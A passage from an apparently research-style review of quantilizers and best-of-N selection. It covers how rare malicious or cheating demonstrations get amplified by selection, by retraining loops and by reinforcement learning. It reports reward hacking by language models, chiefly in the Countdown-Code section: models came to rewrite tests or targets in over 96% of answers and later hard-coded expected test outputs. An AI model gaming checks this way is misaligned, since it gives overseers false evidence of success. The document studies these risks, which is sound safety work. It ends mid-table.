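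The average hidden value of the support replies can be zero even when a few of them do serious harm. Suppose 99% of the replies do unmeasured good worth 1, perhaps because the clerk also corrects a billing error, and the other 1% do unmeasured harm of 99. If the harmful replies have the best ratings, a 1% quantilizer selects only those, and its average hidden value is −99, which is as bad as Carey's limit allows. A designer who put k = 0 into the simple bound k/q would have concluded that selection was free of risk at every q.

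Carey's proof that the limit can't be improved uses a similar construction, in which all the harm comes from the action whose probability the agent raises most, and every other action has the maximum benefit. The benefits matter only because they let the demonstrators' average look acceptable while one action is very harmful.

An audit of average outcomes would miss this even with perfect data, and a small audit could be even more misleading. If the company follows up 100 random replies, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes no harmful ones, and the staff would then appear to do an unmeasured good of 1 per reply.

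The company can avoid the problem by recording harms separately instead of subtracting benefits from them. Counted alone, the harms average 0.99 per reply, so the ordinary bound at q = 1% is 99, which correctly reflects the danger. Otherwise, the company has to set an upper limit on the good that its score doesn't measure. At q = 1%, each unit of that limit adds 99 units to the possible net harm.

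### How many clean checks would it take?

To rely on the bound, designers need evidence that ε is below their limit. They can get it by checking a random sample of demonstrations. If the true rate is ε, the probability that n checks find no malicious demonstrations is (1 − ε)^n, or roughly e^(−nε). This drops to 5% when nε is about 3. So if n checks find none, the 95% upper limit on ε is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

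Establishing a limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean checks. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. In general, the number of clean checks needed is about 3C/(qB).

| Malicious cost C as a multiple of tolerated cost B | Highest tolerable rate at q = 1% | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
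| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how to certify agents that act over many steps, makes the related point that a record without failures bounds risk only when combined with a model of how harmful failures would be.

Existing safety tests for language models are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to sets of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. A model that answers one prompt in a thousand harmfully has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT test. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on it still allows a rate of 0.14%. If malicious demonstrations occurred at that rate, a 1% quantilizer could pick a malicious action one time in seven.

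A dataset can also fail the test when its true rate is below the limit. If the rate is half the limit, 300,000 checks have a 78% chance of including at least one malicious demonstration. If the designers find exactly one, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 4.7/n, so they would need about 474,000 checks in total to meet the same limit.

These figures hold only if the checkers catch every malicious demonstration. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The checkers' recall is the share of malicious demonstrations they catch. With a recall of 50%, the required number of clean checks doubles to 600,000, and with 10% it is 3 million. Recall may well be low here, since the false assurances in the support data got good ratings by fooling the customers.

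If the agent picks directly from 100,000 recordings, the company can't check 300,000, but it can check them all. *Missing data as data* makes the general point that a count of zero from nearly a whole population is stronger evidence than a count of zero from a small part of it. To rule out two or more malicious replies among the 100,000 with 95% confidence, the company must check about 78% of them, and to rule out even one it must check 95%. If a model trained on the recordings supplies the actions, the company can't check everything, because the base distribution is then whatever the model produces, and no finite number of checks can cover it.

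The problem is harder when nobody knows in advance what a malicious action looks like. The designers might then try to show that any kind of action missing from their sample is rare. This takes more data, because many rare kinds exist and some will be missing by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits for problems like this. A cruder calculation uses the fact that at most 100,000 kinds of action can each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 or more. Allowing for all of them raises the required sample from 300,000 to about 1.45 million. Even then, the limit applies to each missing kind separately, not to their combined probability.

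### Small datasets make the outcome a lottery

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 1% works from only 1,000 demonstrations, so it picks from the top ten. The demonstrators act maliciously once in a thousand times, and every malicious action scores at the top. The bound on the chance of a malicious pick, averaged over all the datasets the company might have collected, is 10%. The company has only one of them:

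- 37% of such datasets contain no malicious demonstration, and the agent never picks one;
- 37% contain exactly one, and the agent picks it 10% of the time;
- 26% contain two or more, and at least 20% of the agent's picks are malicious.

The agent keeps drawing from the same ten actions, so a bad dataset doesn't average out over time. With 100,000 demonstrations the problem nearly disappears, because the number of malicious ones would usually be between 80 and 120, and the malicious share of picks between 8% and 12%.

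Very low contamination rates concentrate the cost in fewer datasets. At 1 in 100,000, the rate that just met the tolerance in the example, a set of 1,000 demonstrations has a 1% chance of containing a malicious one. If it does, the agent picks that demonstration one time in ten, at an average cost of 100 per decision. Across a hundred companies with such datasets, the average cost per decision is the tolerated 1, but about one company bears all of it.

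### Choosing q when the contamination rate is known

Designers who do have a reliable upper limit on the share of malicious demonstrations can choose q to suit it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) works out a version of this for an agent that learns from rewards. The agent moves among a set of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, but in some states it observes the wrong reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

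"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves that no agent can guarantee much without some assumption about the errors. The robot can't tell from its readings alone whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. The paper therefore assumes a known maximum number of corrupt states. It also assumes that good states are plentiful: for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For instance, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

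The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Let x be the corrupt share of all states. At least a share 1 − δ of the states qualify, so at most x/(1 − δ) of the qualifying states are corrupt. In the worst case those are worth 0 and the honest ones only δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ·(1 − x/(1 − δ))

Raising δ makes the honest states better but leaves fewer of them, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of those the agent chooses from. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of all states that are corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.97, and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with one that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly everything, and so can one that tries to infer the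 true reward from the observed one.

For a quantilizer, the corresponding rule is to set q to √ε. With ε = 0.1%, q is 3.2%, and at most 3.2% of picks are malicious. With ε = 1%, both figures rise to 10%. The guarantee of Everitt and colleagues becomes worthless when corrupt states could fill the whole selected set, which again happens when ε ≥ q.

That rule doesn't carry over directly to human demonstrations, mainly because it assumes a corrupt state is worth 0 at worst, so a bad pick loses no more than a good pick gains. Suppose a malicious action also does harm H beyond the lost reward. By the same reasoning, the loss is at most about q + ε(1 + H)/q, and the best selected fraction is √(ε(1 + H)). For ε = 0.1%, a harm of 9 raises the best fraction from 3.2% to 10%. A harm of 999 raises it to 100%, which means the quantilizer just imitates the demonstrators.

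The two settings also count contamination differently. Everitt and colleagues weight every state equally, whereas a base distribution weights actions by how often people take them. A loophole that thousands of people use is therefore only one corrupt state in their count, but a large share of the data in a base distribution. Their agent also selects by a reward threshold, which on its own gives no 1/q guarantee. To get a bound, they assume that good states are plentiful, but this assumption fails on hard tasks, where honest success is rare.

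They tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and every other tile was worth 0.1. The formula gives a threshold of δ = 0.8, though its assumption would require at least five tiles worth that much. With four goal tiles, the agent's average true reward at this threshold was 0.77, against 0.01 for a standard learning agent that maximized observed reward. With one goal tile, the agent's average was 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.38.

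That last comparison is weak evidence. No tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 select the same tiles, and choosing with equal probability between one goal tile and the corrupt one should give 0.45 in both cases. The gap must come from something else in the implementation. The results for more goal tiles fit the theory better. Choosing with equal probability should give 0.60 with two goal tiles and 0.72 with four. Across the three thresholds tested, the agents averaged between 0.50 and 0.62 with two and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four.

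## What happens when selection is repeated?

Selection can repeat in two ways. An agent may quantilize thousands of decisions from one unchanging base distribution. The risk per decision then stays the same, and the total risk grows with the number of decisions. Alternatively, developers may train a new model on the selected actions and select again from its outputs. This multiplies the risk per decision by up to 1/q in each round.

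### A thousand decisions in a row

Suppose one of the 100,000 recorded replies is malicious and has the best rating. Staff who act maliciously at that rate have about a 1% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions. An agent with q = 1% has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the malicious reply each time, so its chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

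The expected number of malicious acts rises from 0.01 to 1, the usual factor of 100. If each act costs the company a refund, this is the number that matters, and the cost bound covers the whole run. If a single act does irreversible damage, the chance of at least one matters more. To keep that chance near 1% over 1,000 decisions, the company would need a contamination rate of 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would require checking about 30 million demonstrations and finding none malicious.

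### Plans that need several steps

When a harm occurs only if several actions combine, the factor of 1/q can apply at every step. Taylor illustrates this with two independent games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 12.5% that treats the games separately always names two numbers above 0.875. If it instead ranks pairs of numbers by their sum, it picks at random from the pairs that sum to at least 1.5.

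Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. Separate selection produces one every time, which multiplies the expected cost by 64. Selection over pairs does so once in eight tries, which multiplies the expected cost by 8, the maximum the cost bound allows for q = 12.5%.

Separate selection gives a higher average total, 1.875 against 1.667, but weakens the guarantee to a factor of 64. A designer willing to accept that factor could do slightly better by selecting the top 1/64 of pairs, which average 1.882.

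The gap widens quickly with more steps. Suppose a fraud requires someone to register a fake supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment. If staff take each step once in 1,000 opportunities, independently of the others, they complete the fraud once in a billion. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 1% could take each one 10% of the time and complete the fraud once in 1,000. If it instead quantilized complete sequences with the same q, it would complete the fraud at most once in 10 million.

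People who take the first step of a real fraud usually take the rest, which makes the compounding milder. If everyone who registers a fake supplier goes on to pay it, staff complete the fraud once in 1,000 opportunities and the agent at most once in ten. After the first step, the others are already certain, so selection can't make them more likely. Compounding also requires each step to rank near the top when the agent reaches it. A step whose benefit comes only at the end is unlikely to rank that high unless the score predicts the final outcome.

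### Why costs may not simply add up

Separate selection is safe if the total cost is the sum of a cost for each decision, because each term, and therefore the sum, is then at most 1/q times its base value. Taylor warns against relying on this assumption and gives an example in which it fails badly.

A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50%. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting string as a program. The trading program would cause a catastrophe if its choices spelled out the code of a hostile AI. Random trading would almost never produce that code, even though each choice in the sequence has a base probability of 50%. Someone who assumed that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each trade would wrongly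 conclude that a program that made those choices is at most twice as harmful as random trading.

Taylor thinks separate quantilization is usually not dangerous and doesn't expect it to produce such a sequence, but the additive assumption permits one. Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption could allow separate quantilization and still exclude the trader.

### One selection for the whole task

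The simplest protection against compounding is to select only once. Carey treats an agent's entire policy as a single action and scores whole episodes, so the factor of 1/q applies once per episode, however many steps it has. In one test, a game in which a car must climb a hill, the demonstrations were 901 complete attempts.

This protection removes most of the selection. To limit the overall factor to 100, an agent that quantilized each of 1,000 steps separately would need q = 99.5% at every step, which is close to plain imitation.

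The agent that Everitt and colleagues designed also draws only once, when it chooses the state to stay in. The risk therefore doesn't compound, but the agent never leaves a bad state. A household robot that drew the shower, for example, would stay there.

### What quantilal control guarantees

Kosoy's quantilal control handles tasks in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. It models the task as a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state has a reward and a hidden penalty that is never negative. The reference policy, such as human behaviour, again has an average penalty of at most 1, but the average is now taken over time, with a discount that gives later steps less weight.

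The guarantee depends on the ratio of the time the agent spends in each state to the time the reference policy spends there, using the same weights. Kosoy proves that the agent's worst-case average penalty equals the largest of these ratios. The quantilal policy maximizes the average reward minus a constant times that largest ratio, and the constant sets how cautious the agent is. If the reference policy spends 1/100,000 of its time in a malicious state and the largest ratio is 100, the agent spends at most 1/1,000 of its time there. A policy that enters a state the reference policy never reaches has no guarantee.

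So the factor doesn't compound over the steps of a task. But the guarantee limits the share of time spent in a state, and an agent that misbehaves a thousandth of the time will probably do so at least once in 1,000 steps. A designer who is worried about an irreversible disaster can represent it as a state that the agent never leaves. Suppose the reference policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster at each step, and the discount corresponds to an average horizon of 1,000 steps. The reference policy then spends about 1% of its weighted time in the disaster state. If the largest ratio is 10, the agent can spend at most about 10% of its weighted time there, but a ratio of 100 raises that limit to nearly 100%.

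If the discount shrinks by the same proportion at each step, the best policy depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, this policy has no simple description as a random pick from a top fraction. Kosoy first gave an algorithm that approximates it in polynomial time, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extended this to an exact solution.

The main restriction is that penalties apply to individual states. The guarantee doesn't cover the hostile trader unless the state includes the full record of past trades. A million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be too slow to use. Kosoy also assumes that the designer knows how the environment works, and leaves environments the agent must learn for later research.

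### Training the next model on the selected actions

Suppose the company's model writes 100,000 replies every quarter, and developers train the next model on the best-rated 10%. At the start, 10 of the 100,000 replies are malicious.

| Rounds of selection and retraining | Malicious replies per 100,000 | Chance that 100 random checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 37% |
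| 3 | 10,000 | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 0% |

After n rounds, the malicious share is ε/q^n, up to a maximum of 100%. The table assumes that malicious replies top every ranking and that each model copies its training data exactly. Under these assumptions, four rounds at q = 10% select the same replies as one round at q = 0.01%. A team that runs four rounds in a year can therefore reach a fraction it would never choose for a single round.

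The last column is mildly encouraging, because a small audit between rounds would very probably catch the problem before the final step, provided the checkers can recognize a malicious reply.

Evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions over many generations, have long used the same procedure, called truncation selection. *Pure and Hybrid Evolutionary Computing in Global Optimization of Chemical Structures* (2015) describes it as keeping a proportion p of the population and reproducing each survivor 1/p times. The takeover time is the number of rounds until copies of the best individual fill the population. Rudolph credits this concept to Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*.

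Takeover time depends heavily on the selection rule. When pairs of individuals compete and the better one survives, which amounts to best-of-2 followed by retraining, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 16 or 17 rounds for a population of 10,000. With best-of-10, the malicious share in the support example would be 63% after four rounds and above 99.9% after five. If individuals reproduce in proportion to their scores, and the scores are evenly spread, takeover needs about 92,000 rounds because the best individual scores barely more than the next best. Rules based on rank are faster because they ignore the size of that difference.

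### When the assumptions are weaker

Malicious replies rarely rank highest in every round. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, each reply keeps its score from round to round, and the models still copy exactly. If malicious replies score one standard deviation higher on average, they make up only 0.3% of the pool after four rounds, compared with 22% if they score three standard deviations higher.

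Imperfect copying can slow or speed the growth of malicious replies. If each model produces them at half their share of its training data, the share grows fivefold per round and reaches about 6% after four rounds. But training can also spread a behavior beyond the examples that contained it, and in some experiments reinforcement learning made rare cheating more common.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a gentler form of selection. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, and the one the user chooses may end up in the training data of later models. In the analysis, a user sees K outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. One round multiplies any output's probability by less than K. With four choices, an output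 that starts at 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least seven rounds to make up most of what the model produces.

Softer selection delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the model can fit any distribution, the loop converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce. They also tested this on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes. Within ten rounds the output had collapsed to aeroplanes.

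Aeroplanes are one of ten classes, so the experiment didn't start from a rare output. A second run is closer to a proxy with an unnoticed flaw. Its score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted. This wasn't meant to favour any class, but the mix of classes still grew more and more uneven.

### How much original data does it take?

Adding original data to every round can stop the growth. When Ferbach and colleagues trained on two original photographs for every selected image, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

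For a quantilizer, the required amount is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of each round's training data that comes from selection, with original demonstrations making up the rest. If malicious actions are M times as common as they were originally, the next round makes them at most (1 − s) + M·s/q times as common. When s is smaller than q, this settles at or below

(1 − s)/(1 − s/q)

With q = 10% and s = 5%, the limit is 1.9, so retraining at most roughly doubles the malicious share. The agent's own selection can then multiply that share by ten. With s = 50%, there is no useful limit. In the support example, malicious replies would make up 7% of the model's output after four rounds and 50% after six, by which time every selected reply would be malicious. Keeping half the training data original delays this by only a couple of rounds.

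Likewise, in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues study, their limit on drift from the original distribution holds only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. If users choose from four, the threshold is a quarter.

The people who select outputs may also be malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. Suppose 1% of users always pick a certain harmful output, everyone else always avoids it, and each user sees enough candidates to find it. Under the paper's formula, that output's share becomes 1% after one round, however rare it was before, and stays at 1% in later rounds.

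More generally, Wei and Zhang show that the model still converges on what honest users prefer if malicious users' preferences correlate positively with theirs. If the correlation is negative, this convergence is no longer guaranteed, even with real data added. The result leaves open whether real data would help in a particular case. Convergence on honest users' preferences can also be harmful. At the support desk, honest customers give false assurances the best ratings, so the loop would converge on false assurances even with no malicious raters.

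## What have experiments with contaminated demonstrations shown?

Only one published experiment seems to have tested a quantilizer on recorded human behaviour, and its results were mixed. Later experiments tested related systems, mostly language models trained first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In one, about 1% of the demonstrations were cheats, and some models ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. In another, wrong answers that earned a reward did not become more common.

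### A quantilizer trained on human pinball games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. The most relevant is Video Pinball, where players can use the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the game score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty proportional to the time the ball spent between the bumpers. The demonstrations were 380 human games from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset.

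To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole games by score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all 380 games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score. The maximizer scored well in the game but had a low true reward. The quantilizers had a higher true reward than the maximizer but did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

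Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the cost bound applied, because its penalty is never negative. In the other two, the proxy could miss benefits of any size, which rules out a guarantee for any q below 1. Carey therefore expected quantilization to do best at pinball. The disappointing result doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits how much more an exact quantilizer uses the bumper trick than people do. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the quantilizer will do better than people, and it doesn't cover a network that only approximates the selected games.

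A small q also leaves the network few games to learn from. Of the 380 games, a q of 0.5 keeps 190, 0.1 keeps 38 and 0.01 keeps about four. Carey's paper is inconsistent about which values of q it tested. The methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, while the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

Poor imitation seems more likely to have caused the pinball result than the quantilizers multiplying the bumper trick. If the quantilizers had reproduced the games they were trained on, their scores should have risen as q fell. Carey saw such a rise on the other two tasks but no clear trend in pinball. An agent that used the trick much more often would probably also have scored higher.

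Quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. Carey had 3,835 human attempts at this task, so the quantilizer with q = 0.01 still kept 38 of them, and it did substantially better than imitation. In Mountain Car, where 1% of the attempts is nine, the quantilizers again did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. It did outperform the maximizer on all three, but it outperformed imitation only on Hopper.

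Carey didn't vary the number of recorded games that used the bumper trick, so the experiment can't show how contamination affects the outcome. The earlier grid experiment by Everitt and colleagues used no human demonstrations. There appears to be no later test of a quantilizer on human play, so the remaining evidence comes from related methods.

### Best-of-N selection for a robot

Of these methods, best-of-N sampling is the most similar to quantilization, because it also selects from a fixed base distribution. In the robot experiments of *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, the control model proposed N movements, and a simulator predicted whether each would be safe and how far it would advance the task. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate.

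In one test, the researchers discarded every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the best predicted progress. Any unsafe movement that got through was thus one the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe. The number of decisions with such a movement rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. With two other kinds of simulator error, and a rule that weighed safety against progress, the number rose from 17 to 50 for one kind and from 16 to 42 for the other.

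These increases are between 1.7-fold and 2.9-fold, while the cap on multiplication rose 15-fold, so the unsafe movements evidently didn't have all the top scores. Part of the first increase may also come from the counting method, which left out decisions where no candidate looked safe. A larger N makes such decisions rarer, so the count includes more decisions.

Selection still helped a little on average. Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, the robot broke a safety constraint in 10.3% of runs without selection and 9.1% with N = 75. With an accurate simulator, the rate would have fallen to 4.5%. In some tasks, selection increased violations. When the robot had to place a banana, the violation rate rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. However, each setting had only ten runs, and the researchers picked this task because it showed the effect.

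The unsafe movements in this experiment were ordinary mistakes by the robot-control model, and nobody had planted them. The results therefore show how selection affects rare bad actions, but not how bad demonstrations produce them.

### From 1.2% of the demonstrations to 96% of the answers

*Countdown-Code* gives models numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to combine by arithmetic into a target such as 57. Each model can edit two files, one for its answer and one containing the test that checks it. A model can solve the problem by writing a correct expression, or cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or changing the target to a number it can reach. The proxy is whether the test passes after the edits, and the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem.

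The researchers started with about 16,000 worked answers by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Roughly 190 of those (1.2%) were cheats. o4-mini sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a solution. Keeping only answers that pass is common practice, but it can't remove successful cheats.

The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these answers, then applied reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems. The reward depended on passing the test and on correct formatting, never on the true solution. For comparison, they ran the reinforcement learning on eight models that had not been fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Two of the eight learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the real task.

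The demonstrations changed the outcome for some of those six. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two models from Alibaba, rarely cheated right after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning both cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. The cheating rate stayed near zero for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after the same training, and below 20% for two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that differences in the models' earlier training may explain the different results, but they didn't test the idea.

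When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always produced its most likely next word, it cheated 96.3% of the time, about 80 times the share of cheats in the demonstrations. The highest possible multiple at that contamination rate is about 83. With ordinary random sampling, the model cheated 85% of the time.

All 15,599 demonstrations had the same passing score, so a quantilizer applied to them that breaks ties at random would have picked a cheat 1.2% of the time at any q. The increase came from reinforcement learning, which repeatedly changes the model that supplies the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated selection and retraining than about a single round of quantilization.

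The demonstrations also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had seen them and almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone and always changed the target instead.

#### Cheating on other programming problems

The researchers then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had cheated. The share of these solutions judged to have cheated rose from 3% before any training to 38% after all of it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final shares were between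 10% and 14%.

These figures are approximate, because the judge agreed with human reviewers only moderately to substantially. The models also cheated differently here, with many writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs. This suggests that they had learned a broader habit than rewriting a test file. A quantilizer with a fixed base distribution can't extend a habit to new actions like this, because it can choose only actions already in that distribution.

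#### Removing the cheats before fine-tuning

In another version of the experiment, the researchers deleted every cheating answer before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and left the reinforcement learning unchanged. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model's true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. For this model, then, roughly 190 of the 15,599 demonstrations determined whether it cheated almost never or almost always.

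Two features of the task made this cleaning unusually effective. First, a short calculation shows whether an expression solves the original problem, so the researchers could find every cheat. A support desk has no similar way to find false assurances. Second, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat without the demonstrations. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did, so clean demonstrations might not have kept it from cheating.

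The researchers also tried to suppress cheating during reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning on the contaminated set. Every method brought the cheating rate below 20%, but some damaged honest performance. A strict warning in the prompt reduced the true reward to zero, while under a milder warning it settled near 0.4. When they penalized detected cheats instead, the true reward recovered and kept improving. The penalty's effect also carried over to HumanEval, where the share of cheating fell from 38% to 15%.

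### Why training can multiply one exploit and suppress another

If reinforcement learning only made passing answers more common, it wouldn't favour cheats over honest solutions to the same problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from this ideal case. Training maximizes the average reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence from the original model. If the original model gives an answer with probability p, and the answer's reward r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the best new probability is

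p·e^(r/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every passing answer to a problem grows by the same factor, so the mix of passing answers stays as it was.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that passes 5% of the time, and answers that fail 55% of the time. With β at about 0.43, the probability of each passing answer is multiplied by 10 before division by Z. The shares become 79% correct, 10% wrong but passing, and 11% failing. The wrong answer that passes is twice as common as before, but it still makes up one ninth of the passing answers. That fraction also stays the same under a quantilizer that selects only passing answers and breaks ties at random.

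Real training departs from the ideal because the same parameters are used for every problem. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on others too. Training on problems whose tests accept the wrong answer raises its probability on all problems, and training on problems whose tests reject it lowers that probability.

A simplified version of the calculation by Li and colleagues shows which push wins. Let V be the pass rate, assumed equal on all problems, and let u be the fraction of problems that accept a particular wrong answer. Suppose also that the model is equally likely to give that answer on every problem. Each accepting problem pushes it up in proportion to 1 − V, and each rejecting problem pushes it down in proportion to V. The net push is proportional to

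u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So a wrong answer tends to spread if it works on nearly all problems and to disappear if it works on few. As training raises the pass rate, a wrong answer has to work on more problems to keep spreading. Other things also influence the model, so the formula suggests whether a wrong answer will become more or less common but doesn't predict its final rate.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems, using a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The test for each problem accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, and demonstrations of the wrong answers made up 3% of the initial training target. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers across problems. They then varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, while each test still accepted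 exactly one wrong answer.

With Adam, a standard training algorithm, the wrong share fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer and rose to 16.0% when all 64 problems had the same one. The second result is uncertain because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, and their median, 11%, was below the starting share. Other training settings gave a much clearer increase. The table shows the change in the wrong share in percentage points.

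| Training method | A different wrong answer for each problem | One wrong answer shared by all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam with a learning rate three times as high | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, the method that *Countdown-Code* also used | −10.3 | +66.3 |

With plain gradient descent, a simpler method, the shared wrong answer took over completely and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

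To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model. The wrong share then hardly depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When all 64 did, the wrong share fell by 9.0 points, and the copies answered 95.9% of the problems correctly. A quantilizer with a fixed base distribution resembles these separate copies in that selecting an action in one situation doesn't change what it does in another.

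The number of errors in a test can therefore be a poor predictor of the damage they cause. In another experiment, the tests for each problem accepted two wrong answers, one shared by all the problems and one unique to that problem. After training, the model was 98.7% accurate if the shared answer had been removed from the tests, but 90.9% accurate if the unique answers had been removed instead, even though both changes corrected the same number of errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

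These results come from a model with about 100,000 parameters and two-digit answers, and they depend on the training settings. At the two highest learning rates, even wrong answers that were accepted for only one problem became more common. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model restored the original mix, as expected in the ideal case. But when each problem had its own wrong answer, the stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it also prevented training from suppressing the wrong answers.

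### Weak tests that did not make errors spread

In *Countdown-Code*, a model can pass every problem by rewriting the test, whereas ordinary weak tests accept different mistakes on different problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of training on such weak tests. The study used 250 programming tasks, each with about three original tests that accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained one set of models with these tests as the reward and another with roughly a hundred newer tests per task. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang repeated the experiment with two others of similar size.

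Some wrong programs did pass the weaker tests and earn rewards. For the main model, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Others had failed because of faults in the newer tests. But over 400 training steps, the share of wrong programs among rewarded answers stayed flat in two of the models and fell in the third. It did not grow in a longer run of the main experiment either.

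The untrained models already produced the same wrong programs, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. Models trained with the weaker tests also lost little real ability. On tasks outside the training set, they ended 0.2 percentage points behind the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that this difference between the exploits could explain why cheating spread in *Countdown-Code* and errors didn't spread in Zhang's study. Nobody has measured the relevant quantities in either experiment. Their theory also predicts that mistakes specific to one task become rarer, but in two of Zhang's three models the share didn't change. The studies differ in other ways too. Zhang's models saw no cheating demonstrations, and most were smaller than the models that cheated heavily in *Countdown-Code*.

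A quantilizer or best-of-N selection can make an exploit more common even if it works on only one task. If honest programs rarely pass that task's tests, a wrong program that passes them can make up much of what gets selected. Zhang's results show that training on weak tests doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, but they don't lower the risk from selecting among the model's outputs.

### Does the share or the number of bad demonstrations matter?

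*Countdown-Code* also varied the amount of contamination. The researchers built three training sets of 2,000 answers each, with cheats making up 5%, 10% or 20%. They fine-tuned three small models on each set and then applied reinforcement learning. The approximate final cheating rates were:

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
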